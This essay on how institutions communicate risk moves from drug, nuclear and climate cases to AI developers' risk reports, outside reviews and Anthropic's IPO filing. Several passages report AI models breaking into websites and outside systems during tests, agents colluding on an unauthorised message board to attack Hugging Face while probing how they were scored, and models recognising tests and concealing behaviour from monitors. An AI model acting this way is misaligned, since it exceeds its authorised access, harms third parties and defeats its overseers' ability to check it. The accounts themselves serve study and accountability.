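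People also judge a risk by what an institution does about it. The agencies described the clots as extremely rare and stopped the vaccine nationwide on the same day. Many people must have concluded that officials wouldn't do that for a one-in-a-million risk. The ambulance company would confuse residents in the same way if it told them that misplaced calls were rare and then switched its software off for a week. It could reduce the confusion by explaining beforehand how many misplaced calls would lead it to switch the software off.

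### The reassurances nobody remembers

Three Mile Island, BSE and Fukushima are famous because things went wrong. Suppose 100 companies tell their neighbours a plant is safe, and 97 of the plants run for forty years without an accident. The inquiries, memoirs and lectures on risk communication will be about the other three. Anyone who studies only the inquiries will find that reassurance failed every time, although it failed in only 3% of all cases.

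Some of the 97 would still have over-reassured people, by claiming to know more than they did, even though they were never proved wrong. Others would have been telling the truth on good evidence. The British government insisted from 1998 onwards that the MMR vaccine did not cause autism, and it was right. Many parents doubted it, and the share of English two-year-olds who had the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04. Some of those parents remembered being told that beef was safe. If that was why they refused, the beef assurances did some of their damage years later, to unvaccinated children. But nobody has been able to separate this effect from that of the newspaper stories about autism.

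False alarms are also easy to forget, though a few are famous. In 1976 American officials warned of a swine flu epidemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after some vaccinated people developed a paralysing nerve disease.

The victims of false reassurance are also usually easier to identify than the victims of a warning. When an institution wrongly reassures people, families often know who was harmed and can demand an inquiry. But no parent can know that her son would have been prescribed an antidepressant if the Food and Drug Administration had worded its boxed warning differently. Researchers can only estimate the number of such cases by comparing the actual trend with the projected one. Famous cases therefore probably exaggerate how often reassurance fails and understate the harm that warnings do.

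To compare reassurances and warnings fairly, researchers would have to list the messages before they knew the outcomes, for example every safety announcement a regulator made in ten years, and then follow up all of them. Nobody seems to have done this for reassurances. For warnings, Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues came closest in 2012, when they reviewed 49 studies of how patients and doctors had responded to the Food and Drug Administration's announcements about drug risks. A third of the studies were about antidepressants, so even this review covered one famous case much more heavily than ordinary warnings.

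AI is young enough that an outside body could start now to list every assurance and warning that a developer publishes. The list would have to include unremarkable statements, and each entry would record the evidence the developer had that day and what outcome would later show the statement was right.

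## How to report disagreement and answer critics

Suppose the ambulance company has six engineers, who all accept that the software put 1 urgent call in 1,000 into the slow queue during testing. Four expect about the same rate in the third city, but the other two think the local accents could triple it. Should the company tell residents that its engineers disagree? The experiments on ranges suggest that it can admit its figure may be off without losing much trust, but participants in those experiments weren't told that experts disagreed.

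### What disagreement does to belief

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) sorted 68 experiments with 38,947 participants by the kind of uncertainty each message mentioned.

| Kind of uncertainty | What the ambulance company might write | Effect on belief and trust |
|---|---|---|
| Technical (a range or probability) | "Between 12 and 30 misplaced calls a year" | Positive or none |
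| Deficient (a known gap) | "We haven't tested your accents" | Mixed |
| Scientific (any finding may change) | "Later research may alter this figure" | Mixed, with few studies |
| Consensus (experts or studies conflict) | "Two of our six engineers expect more" | Often negative, never positive |

Gustafson and Rice call an effect negative when readers believed the message less, found it less credible or were less inclined to follow it. Their list of results contains an exception to each of the clear patterns. In Johnson and Slovic's 1995 work, a range made the source seem less expert, and in a 2006 study of electromagnetic fields, disagreement made people think better of the state of scientific knowledge.

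Disagreement had a negative effect in 17 of the 48 publications reviewed. In seven of those 17, the only overall fall was in how certain the experts seemed or how certain readers felt. Both should fall when people learn that experts disagree. The fall is a mistake only when the experts mostly agree, as they do about vaccines and autism, the subject of one of the seven publications.

Gustafson and Rice also left out experiments that measured whether people had understood a message correctly. Their review can therefore show that disagreement makes a message less persuasive, but not whether it brings beliefs closer to the evidence. Researchers also measure uncertainty in so many ways that their results are hard to compare. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) counted 68 measures in 58 studies.

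Reporting disagreement doesn't always damage a message. In *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, Gustafson and Rice (2019) tested all four kinds of uncertainty on 2,247 Americans. Disagreement did some damage to a message about climate change but none to messages about food labels or dangerous machinery. The effect also depends on what people already think. In one experiment in the review, reading that scientists disagreed about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more favourable towards them and opponents less so.

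### False consensus and false balance

A company that publishes only what all its experts accept avoids this problem, but it may leave out the most serious risks. In 2007 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range didn't include any speeding-up of the ice sheets' slide into the sea. This was the most alarming possibility, but scientists understood it least and couldn't agree on how fast the ice might move. The panel stated the omission beside the figures, but anyone who remembered only "59 centimetres" would think that was the worst case.

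Journalists more often make the opposite mistake of giving a fringe view as much space as a well-supported one. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural variation explained it.

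Quoting one expert from each side may make readers overestimate disagreement, even if they are also told how many experts hold each view. Derek Koehler told people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various claims, and showed some of them one comment from each side as well. On questions where nearly all the economists agreed, people who read the comments thought the panel was more divided than people who saw only the counts did. If the ambulance company quotes one engineer from each side, residents may remember an even division, even if they are told that the engineers split four to two.

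Claiming strong agreement is also risky when the audience is distrustful. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen told Americans that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts held a certain view on environmental policy. Higher agreement increased support for the policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who didn't. Gustafson and Rice suggest that the distrustful group may have suspected collusion. AI developers write for many such people, so saying "all our experts agree" may be a poor way to reassure them, even when it is true.

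### The climate panel's scales

The climate panel now follows guidance from 2010 and rates evidence and agreement separately. Evidence can be limited, medium or robust, and agreement can be low, medium or high. The panel then combines the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. When it knows enough to give a probability, it uses another set of words with fixed meanings, in which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

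Separating evidence from agreement is useful because experts can agree for bad reasons. If all six engineers expect 1 in 1,000 in the third city but nobody has tested a call from there, agreement is high and evidence is limited. Flage and Aven's criteria for strong and weak knowledge combine both into one rating, so readers can't tell which is missing.

In 2021 the panel used the scales to assess the system of Atlantic currents that warms north-west Europe. It judged it very likely that the system will weaken this century, but had low confidence in any estimate of how much. It had only medium confidence that the system won't collapse abruptly before 2100. These ratings show readers that scientists mostly agree on the direction of change but are much less sure about the worst case. The panel handled the ice sheets differently, giving its main projections for sea level and adding that it couldn't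 rule out a rise of nearly two metres by 2100 if emissions are very high, a figure in which it had low confidence.

The scales have weaknesses. The summaries that most people read usually give only the combined level of confidence, so "medium" could mean disagreement or thin evidence. Readers also interpret the probability words as closer to 50% than the panel intended, as David Budescu and colleagues found in tests in 24 countries. Printing the numbers beside the words helped.

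### Dissent inside a regulator

The scales summarise what a whole field thinks, but sometimes one employee believes her organisation is making a dangerous mistake. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure for this, called a differing professional opinion. The employee writes down her objection, and a panel that had no part in the decision examines it and writes a report. She can propose one of the panel's members. A senior manager then decides, and she can appeal to the agency's top official. If she agrees, the agency can publish the file. Staff can also refuse to sign a document and attach their reasons to it.

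Michael Peck, the agency's former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should shut down until its owner proved the equipment would survive. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014.

By then the environmental group Friends of the Earth had already released Peck's objection, and the press had presented it as a secret warning. The agency published the file afterwards, so anyone can now compare Peck's argument with the panel's answer, which is much more useful than knowing only that an inspector was worried. If the agency had published both before the leak, fewer people would have wondered why it was keeping quiet. The procedure guarantees employees a written answer but doesn't give them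 the power to shut down the plant.

### Overriding the advisers on aducanumab

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes how its outside advisers vote. In November 2020 it consulted a committee about aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had run two trials of the same design. A high dose seemed to slow patients' decline slightly in one trial but not in the other. The FDA asked the committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten advisers voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

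The agency approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021 and required Biogen to run another trial. It reasoned that aducanumab removes amyloid plaques from the brain, which it considered reasonably likely to help patients. The advisers hadn't voted on that argument. An agency official had told them at their meeting that the agency wasn't using plaques as a substitute for evidence of benefit. Three advisers resigned within days of the approval.

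About two weeks after the approval, the agency released internal memos that showed its staff had been divided too. The head of its statistics office thought the evidence didn't justify any kind of approval, while the head of its drug centre supported the decision.

Several large hospitals refused to give patients the drug. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, limited coverage mostly to patients in clinical trials. A congressional investigation criticised the FDA for working unusually closely with Biogen. The company dropped the drug in 2024.

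The published votes and memos let hospitals and insurers judge the evidence for themselves, and many lost confidence in the decision because they found the evidence as weak as the advisers had. The public got the decision first and had to work out the reasons for it from the memos. An agency can have good reasons to overrule a committee, but when it does, it should explain on the same day which question the advisers answered, which question it answered instead, and why answering that one was enough.

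### Disagreement among AI experts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the closest AI equivalent to a climate panel's reports. It says that some economists expect new work to make up for the work AI replaces, while others expect employment and wages to fall. It adds that early data show no effect on total employment but some decline in demand for junior workers in occupations exposed to AI. It also describes experts as divided over how likely people are to lose control of AI systems, and it separates that question from what present systems can do.

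Putting the data next to the dispute is good practice because readers can see what the economists are arguing about. But "some" and "others" could mean an even split or 95 against 5. Adding a poll of the contributors, with each side's main reason, would show how many hold each view and why.

Disagreements can also look larger than they are. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model that did not reliably stay within the limits its users had set. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected comments for journalists. Three of the scientists differed over whether to slow down:

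- Fazl Barez of Oxford saw real momentum for a slowdown and wanted independent oversight, without companies capturing regulation for their own benefit.
- Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield thought slowing down "isn't the point" and wanted enforceable rules led by governments.
- Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's wanted to slow deployment until companies deal with the risks, but to continue research.

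All three experts approved of OpenAI's decision, and Barez and Newman-Griffis agreed that companies shouldn't be left to make such decisions alone. They disagreed mostly about policy. A journalist could fairly write "Experts split on AI slowdown", but that headline would leave out what they agreed on. Only Baronchelli pointed out that OpenAI's published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm, which is what readers most need to know. Three comments picked by a press office can't show what AI researchers in general think.

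Some of the strongest disagreement comes from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. Giving up money is good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show that he is right or how many former colleagues agree with him.

Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, works at Anthropic, which has given him an official part in criticising it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's models to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report alongside an internal review by Hubinger and Daniel Ziegler and a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

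The report's "very low" and Hubinger's "more than 10%" could both be right, because the report was about misbehaviour by the models in use in summer 2025, while Hubinger's figure covers every AI system built in the next ten years. A member of the public who reads both without an explanation will probably think that somebody is lying, so a company whose scientists make such forecasts should print them beside its own assessment and explain the difference.

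Anthropic also has a channel for staff who suspect that it has broken its safety policy. According to Anthropic (2026), a March update added a way to ask about possible violations informally. The channel wouldn't help someone like Peck, who thought his organisation had followed a procedure and reached the wrong answer. An AI developer could copy the nuclear regulator and promise such people a panel, a written reply, and publication if they want it.

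### How to answer an informed critic

Outsiders can be as well informed as staff, so a company needs a way to answer them too. Suppose a nurse writes in the third city's newspaper that the ambulance software "isn't safe for people having strokes". Answering the nurse well takes more work than replying that the software has passed rigorous testing, as the company's press officer will want to do.

The company should begin by restating the critic's objection and asking her whether the restatement is accurate. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport recommended this for debates in general. She might correct the company by saying that she accepts the 1 in 1,000 average and that her complaint is about slurred speech.

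*The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shows what can happen without this check. Amodei wrote that pessimists assume AI will be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a straw man and quotes an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that holds the pessimistic view. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, says that the number of goals is irrelevant, because a superintelligence that wanted a hundred things would be as dangerous as one that wanted paperclips, and that examples with one goal are just easier to explain.

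Amodei went on to describe a more moderate version of the worry, which he shares, so the two sides are closer than the argument makes them seem. Yudkowsky could still be wrong about the danger, but evidence that AI systems have many goals doesn't count against him. Someone who read only the essay would think it did. Amodei could probably have caught the mistake by emailing MIRI before publication.

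Once the company understands the nurse, it should sort her complaint into questions of fact, forecast and value. The question of fact is how often the software misplaces slurred calls, which engineers can measure. The forecast is how many stroke patients will call next year. The question of value is whether 1 in 50 is tolerable if everyone else gets faster help. People often argue about all three at once, and each side then thinks the other is ignoring the evidence.

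The company should then concede whatever the nurse got right, in the same place it made the original claim. It should also say what would change its plan. For example, it could promise to send every slurred call to a human if more than 5 of 500 test recordings end up in the slow queue. The nurse may think 5 is too many, but she can check whether the company keeps its promise.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

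We can test this method on a real exchange. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The worry is that AI able to do research by itself could advance dangerous technologies, including AI, faster than people can manage.

Anthropic's automated tests had nearly stopped being useful because Claude Opus 4.6 was doing so well on them. On one test it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out the ability of an entry-level researcher. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if it had better tools. It summarised the result as "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

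METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the background to that sentence. Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer, and Anthropic went back to ask them what they meant. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, but it received only summaries of them. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

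METR also found the survey's answer options too coarse. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 1 in 1,000, so the survey couldn't support the words "very low". Another objection was that AI could greatly accelerate research without completely replacing anyone, for instance if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

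Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. By the time METR finished its review, it had its own test results, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. METR (2026) said in its summary of the original review that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It would therefore have been misleading to run the headline "Evaluator confirms model is low-risk" or "Evaluator rejects Anthropic's safety case".

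METR restated Anthropic's case well, in a synopsis at the start of its review. It sent the company a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, so Anthropic had time to object. It also graded every objection as minor, significant or critical, according to whether it would change the conclusion, and found none that was critical. Grading is a useful addition to the method because it lets readers see at once that an objection about a missing answer doesn't overturn the whole report.

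METR and Anthropic settled the factual dispute about the sixteenth answer by checking the records. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence and to add that the survey had asked about only "modest" improvements to the model's tools, and it removed both objections from an updated version of its review. It kept its other objections, including those about the 50% option and partial automation. Correcting a sentence couldn't answer these, because they are partly about forecasts and partly about how much proof a company should need before it calls a risk very low. Anthropic's replies seem to be public only through METR's account, so it is hard to tell whether the company accepts these objections or has an answer to them.

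Anthropic did worst at saying what would change its plan. It wrote that if it became less confident about the model's limits, its risk reports would have to be more comprehensive, but it did not say what evidence would make it less confident or what it would then do with the model. METR was more specific, recommending a larger survey with an option such as "<1% chance" and suggesting tracking how quickly AI training becomes more efficient. Anthropic could have gone further by stating in advance which safeguards it would add if, for example, one in ten staff surveyed put the chance above 10%.

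Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review. It removed nothing, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had not appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details.

Readers without special access have also prompted changes to Anthropic's documents. After the company rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, some readers noticed that a threshold about doubling the rate of progress could refer either to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that the threshold referred to capabilities, explained the change on its website and published a marked-up copy. The point was easy to concede, but anyone can check how the company dealt with it.

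Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic's August report more severely in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which went through it claim by claim. He accepted that widespread hidden misbehaviour in current models is very unlikely, but rejected the claim that Anthropic would probably limit the harm if it existed, since by definition nobody would have detected it. He also doubted that the company's monitoring would catch an out-of-control model. During one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's troubles that summer.

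Because general assurances about monitoring won't answer this criticism, Anthropic could test its monitors. An outside team could secretly stage the same kind of failure 50 times, and Anthropic could then publish how many the monitors caught and how long each detection took.

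## Can a company that profits be believed?

Suppose the ambulance company prints its range, admits that it hasn't tested the software on local accents, and gives the nurse a proper answer. Residents may still point out that the company will lose its contract if they decide the software is dangerous. They can't see inside the company, so they have to work out how much to adjust what it tells them, and in which direction.

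### What Merck told doctors about Vioxx

In 1999 the drug company Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller that it hoped would be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. It tested this in a trial called VIGOR, in which about 4,000 arthritis patients took Vioxx and about 4,000 took naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck received the results in March 2000. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems, but they had 20 heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen.

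More patients had heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen, but the trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. Merck told doctors that naproxen was the reason. That was possible, but naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks (16 out of 20) to explain the whole difference, and aspirin prevents perhaps a third. On 9 March 2000, Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, had emailed colleagues that the heart problems were "clearly there" and came from the way Vioxx worked. Merck later said that he changed his mind after seeing more data.

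The New England Journal of Medicine published the trial that November, with 17 heart attacks reported in the Vioxx group. Three more had happened after the cut-off date for heart problems, which was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems. In 2005 the journal's editors objected that at least two of the authors had known about these three well before publication. The authors replied that they had kept to their plan. The FDA had put the full count on its website in February 2001.

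Merck told its sales staff not to bring up the Vioxx trial. According to documents that Congressman Henry Waxman published in 2005, it gave them a card to show worried doctors. The card suggested that patients on Vioxx were eight times less likely to die of heart attacks and strokes than patients on other anti-inflammatory drugs. When Merck claimed in a May 2001 press release that Vioxx had a favourable record on heart safety, the FDA called the claim "simply incomprehensible".

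The answer came from a trial that did have a placebo group. Merck was running it to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Patients on Vioxx had about 15 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 1,000 patients a year, and those on placebo had about 8. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after some 20 million Americans had taken it. It later paid $4.85 billion to settle patients' claims, without admitting fault, and $830 million to settle with shareholders.

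Most of the figures Merck published were accurate. But where the data left a question open, the company picked the explanation that was better for sales and presented it to doctors as settled. It planned a large trial of heart safety but never ran it. AI developers also face many open questions. When a model misbehaves in a test, for example, its developer can blame the model or an unrealistic test, and blaming the test will usually cost the company less money.

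### Distrust without fear

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public is, but they are nearly as likely to distrust the companies developing it. In April 2025, Pew Research Center published a report comparing about 5,400 American adults with about 1,000 AI experts. Only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts. Yet 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

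More recent surveys in Europe and America also show distrust of the executives who promote AI, according to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026). But Gallup and Bentley University found that the share of Americans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025.

All these questions are about conduct, and people who doubt a company's conduct may still believe its warnings. Pollsters would learn more by showing people one specific claim, naming the company to only half of them, and asking everyone how likely the claim is to be true.

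### The charge that warnings are marketing

Critics accused Merck of hiding a danger, whereas many critics of AI companies accuse them of advertising one. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, experts, analysts and former government evaluators said the companies seemed to want public favour and the chance to set their own safety rules. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for calls to slow down. Trump calls talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

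Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* adds that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, called the fears a "distraction", and that Chinese state media called Anthropic's position "a response to Chinese competition". Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another suspicion, that the companies want an excuse to cut their enormous spending.

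It is hard to see how the same warnings could be meant to raise a company's share price, excuse it from investing, and help its Chinese rivals. Some of the accusers also have interests of their own. Nvidia, for example, would sell fewer chips in a slowdown.

Investors disagree about whether the warnings help the company. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), one said that attention is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the tour where a company pitches its first public sale of shares to investors. Another, Paul Kedrosky, said some investors feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company.

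Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the seven founders' combined stakes at nearly $150 billion. Anthropic's warnings didn't stop people from buying the shares, but the sale doesn't show that the warnings attracted buyers.

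A more useful test is whether a warning makes the product look good. Dario Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the internet. That is alarming, but customers could also take it as a sign that the technology is very powerful, so it is plausible that the warning was marketing. Anthropic also admitted that for months it failed to notice its own models breaking into other people's websites. It is hard to believe that this admission was marketing, because it makes the product look bad.

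### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that companies are more comfortable discussing unproven threats than hacking incidents, mass surveillance, data centres' effect on the environment, or AI in warfare. In her view they are "deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today", which could be true even if the executives are sincere. She points out that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people.

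Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this in a 2025 paper, with three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its benefits, or about its present harms, such as biased decisions, and then said how worried they were about various dangers. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

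So worrying about extinction doesn't seem to make readers worry less about other harms. But Shoker was talking mainly about what companies and officials discuss, and their time is limited. A legislative committee that spends an afternoon on runaway superintelligence can't spend it on police surveillance, however much its members care about both. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of coverage. Researchers could test the rest of Shoker's claim by counting the subjects of hearings and news stories before and after each major warning.

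### The companies' reply

Anthropic's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, long before its share sale. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had paused training of its most advanced models. When CBS News asked Amodei about the charge of "safety theater" in 2025, he said that "some of the things just can be verified now", while others would depend on the future (*Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*).

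His fullest reply, the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (12 September 2026), proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but it did not promise to slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's later share prospectus that this is still its position.

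Anthropic has also made choices that lost it business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's dispute with the US government, which began when Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War declared the company a national security risk. Both uses are close to the present harms on Shoker's list, so here at least, worrying about extinction didn't stop the company from acting on more immediate risks.

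This costly refusal, like Coxon's decision to leave before his shares vested, is good evidence of sincerity but not of sound judgement about the risk. It also doesn't show that the company's other statements can all be trusted, and a good reputation for safety may make people more willing to believe a reassurance that the company hasn't justified.

### Ninety-three pages of risk

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus for investors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of its 335 pages cover "risk factors". SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages for them. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's section and 15,600 in Meta's.

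American law encourages companies to list many risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its filing contained a false statement about something important or left out a fact that investors needed. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Courts are also more forgiving of a forecast that goes wrong if specific warnings came with it. Companies therefore have reason to include even unnecessary warnings, which take only a paragraph each, because a missing one can cost billions. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, calls sprawling lists of risks common.

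The length of the list is therefore poor evidence of candour or of danger. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, ranked second in Mills's comparison with 50,400 words. That is more than three times Meta's total, though few people think quantum computers have done more harm than Facebook.

Securities law is better at making companies disclose facts. A company can mislead investors by writing that something "could" happen when it already has, and in 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook on this ground over the misuse of users' data. Perhaps with such cases in mind, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, the model found a password, gained administrator access, changed settings and reached somebody's personal information. The company said it found no evidence that the models pursued goals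 beyond their assigned tasks.

The company also conceded that its safety tests have limits. In a draft that Reuters saw in September, described in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, it acknowledged that models may recognise a test, creating "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". In the published filing, as Nolan quotes it, the company added that its ability to measure how well its models follow human intentions "may decline as a result" of the models getting better at concealment. This is more useful to a reader than most of the other pages, because it affects how much to trust every test result the company publishes.

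The warnings about humanity are vaguer. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or give it a high degree of autonomy. It acknowledged that people "within our organization" share the concern. But Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek account based on Politico's, reports that the filing attributes the warning to researchers and policymakers.

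Anthropic's people have been much blunter elsewhere. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and that it was deeply unclear whether our institutions were mature enough to wield it. In 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% (Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). His colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" (quoted in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*).

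Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus covers existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice" and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Mills calls the document unusually candid, but the two are comparing it with different things. Anthropic's warnings are extraordinary for a company selling shares, though mild compared with what its own leaders have said.

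Lawyers may not be the whole explanation, because Amodei is sometimes evasive in person too. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who posts as So8res, writes that Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to an answer when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Soares wants AI development to stop, so he isn't a neutral judge of Amodei's answers, but anyone can check his account by watching the interview.

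Without a record of past cases, nobody can say whether 25% or "could" fits the evidence better. The fairer complaint is that an investor who reads only the filing's warning won't learn how likely the chief executive thinks a catastrophe is. Anthropic could have published its leaders' estimates, along with their reasons and disagreements.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, observes that harms appear in the prospectus as possible costs to Anthropic. Better wording wouldn't fix this limitation either. The filing even lists the company's public statements about risk as a hazard, because they "may be used against us in litigation". It mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover the harm the company's products could do to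 everyone else. He runs a register of such harms with Oxfam and would like companies to consult it, but his argument doesn't depend on the register.

Such a statement could include figures that auditors can check. The September draft called safety work "resource-intensive" but did not state how much Anthropic spends on it. The company had said separately that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. An auditor could verify the share for a whole year.

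### What outsiders can check

A reader who can't judge a company's motives can still ask whether anyone else could find mistakes in its claims. Nobody can test the ambulance company's claim that safety is its highest priority. But if the company says its software put 20 of 20,000 urgent calls into the slow queue, and gives the recordings to the city's health department, the department can repeat the test.

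TEPCO badly needed outside checking by 2021, when Japan decided to release treated water from the Fukushima plant into the sea. The treatment removes most radioactive substances but leaves tritium, so TEPCO dilutes the water before releasing it. Japan asked the International Atomic Energy Agency to review the plan. In July 2023 the agency reported that the plan met international safety standards and that the release would have a negligible effect on people and the environment. The agency keeps staff at the plant, has laboratories in several countries repeat TEPCO's measurements, and publishes the results itself. Its member states fund it, and Japan is one of the largest contributors, so sceptics can question its independence.

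The review didn't persuade China, which banned Japanese seafood on the day the release began. In 2024 Japan and the agency agreed to let scientists from China and other countries take their own samples, which was a better answer to suspicion than another report would have been. China lifted the ban for most of Japan in 2025, then stopped imports again within months during a quarrel over Taiwan, so the radiation readings were not its only concern. The agency also never judged whether Japan should have released the water. Japan had decided to release it before asking for the review, and many local fishermen opposed the decision.

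AI companies have begun to let outsiders investigate accidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research examined the incident. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

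METR's policy is not to take payment from AI developers for its evaluations, though they have given it free use of their models. An investigation like this still depends heavily on the developer's records. But Hugging Face had records too, and had disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, so OpenAI would have found it hard to make the incident sound much smaller than it was. When a model misbehaves entirely inside its developer's computers, outsiders don't have a second company's records to check the developer's account against. An investigation of one accident also can't show how many others went unnoticed.

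Evaluators who work inside a company might notice more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR now has access like an employee's. The company's reason is that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms, which vary a good deal between evaluators:

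| Evaluator | What it can examine | Who decides what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Internal systems, with six people on site, but not customer data, legal advice or the models' architecture | METR, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic must approve |
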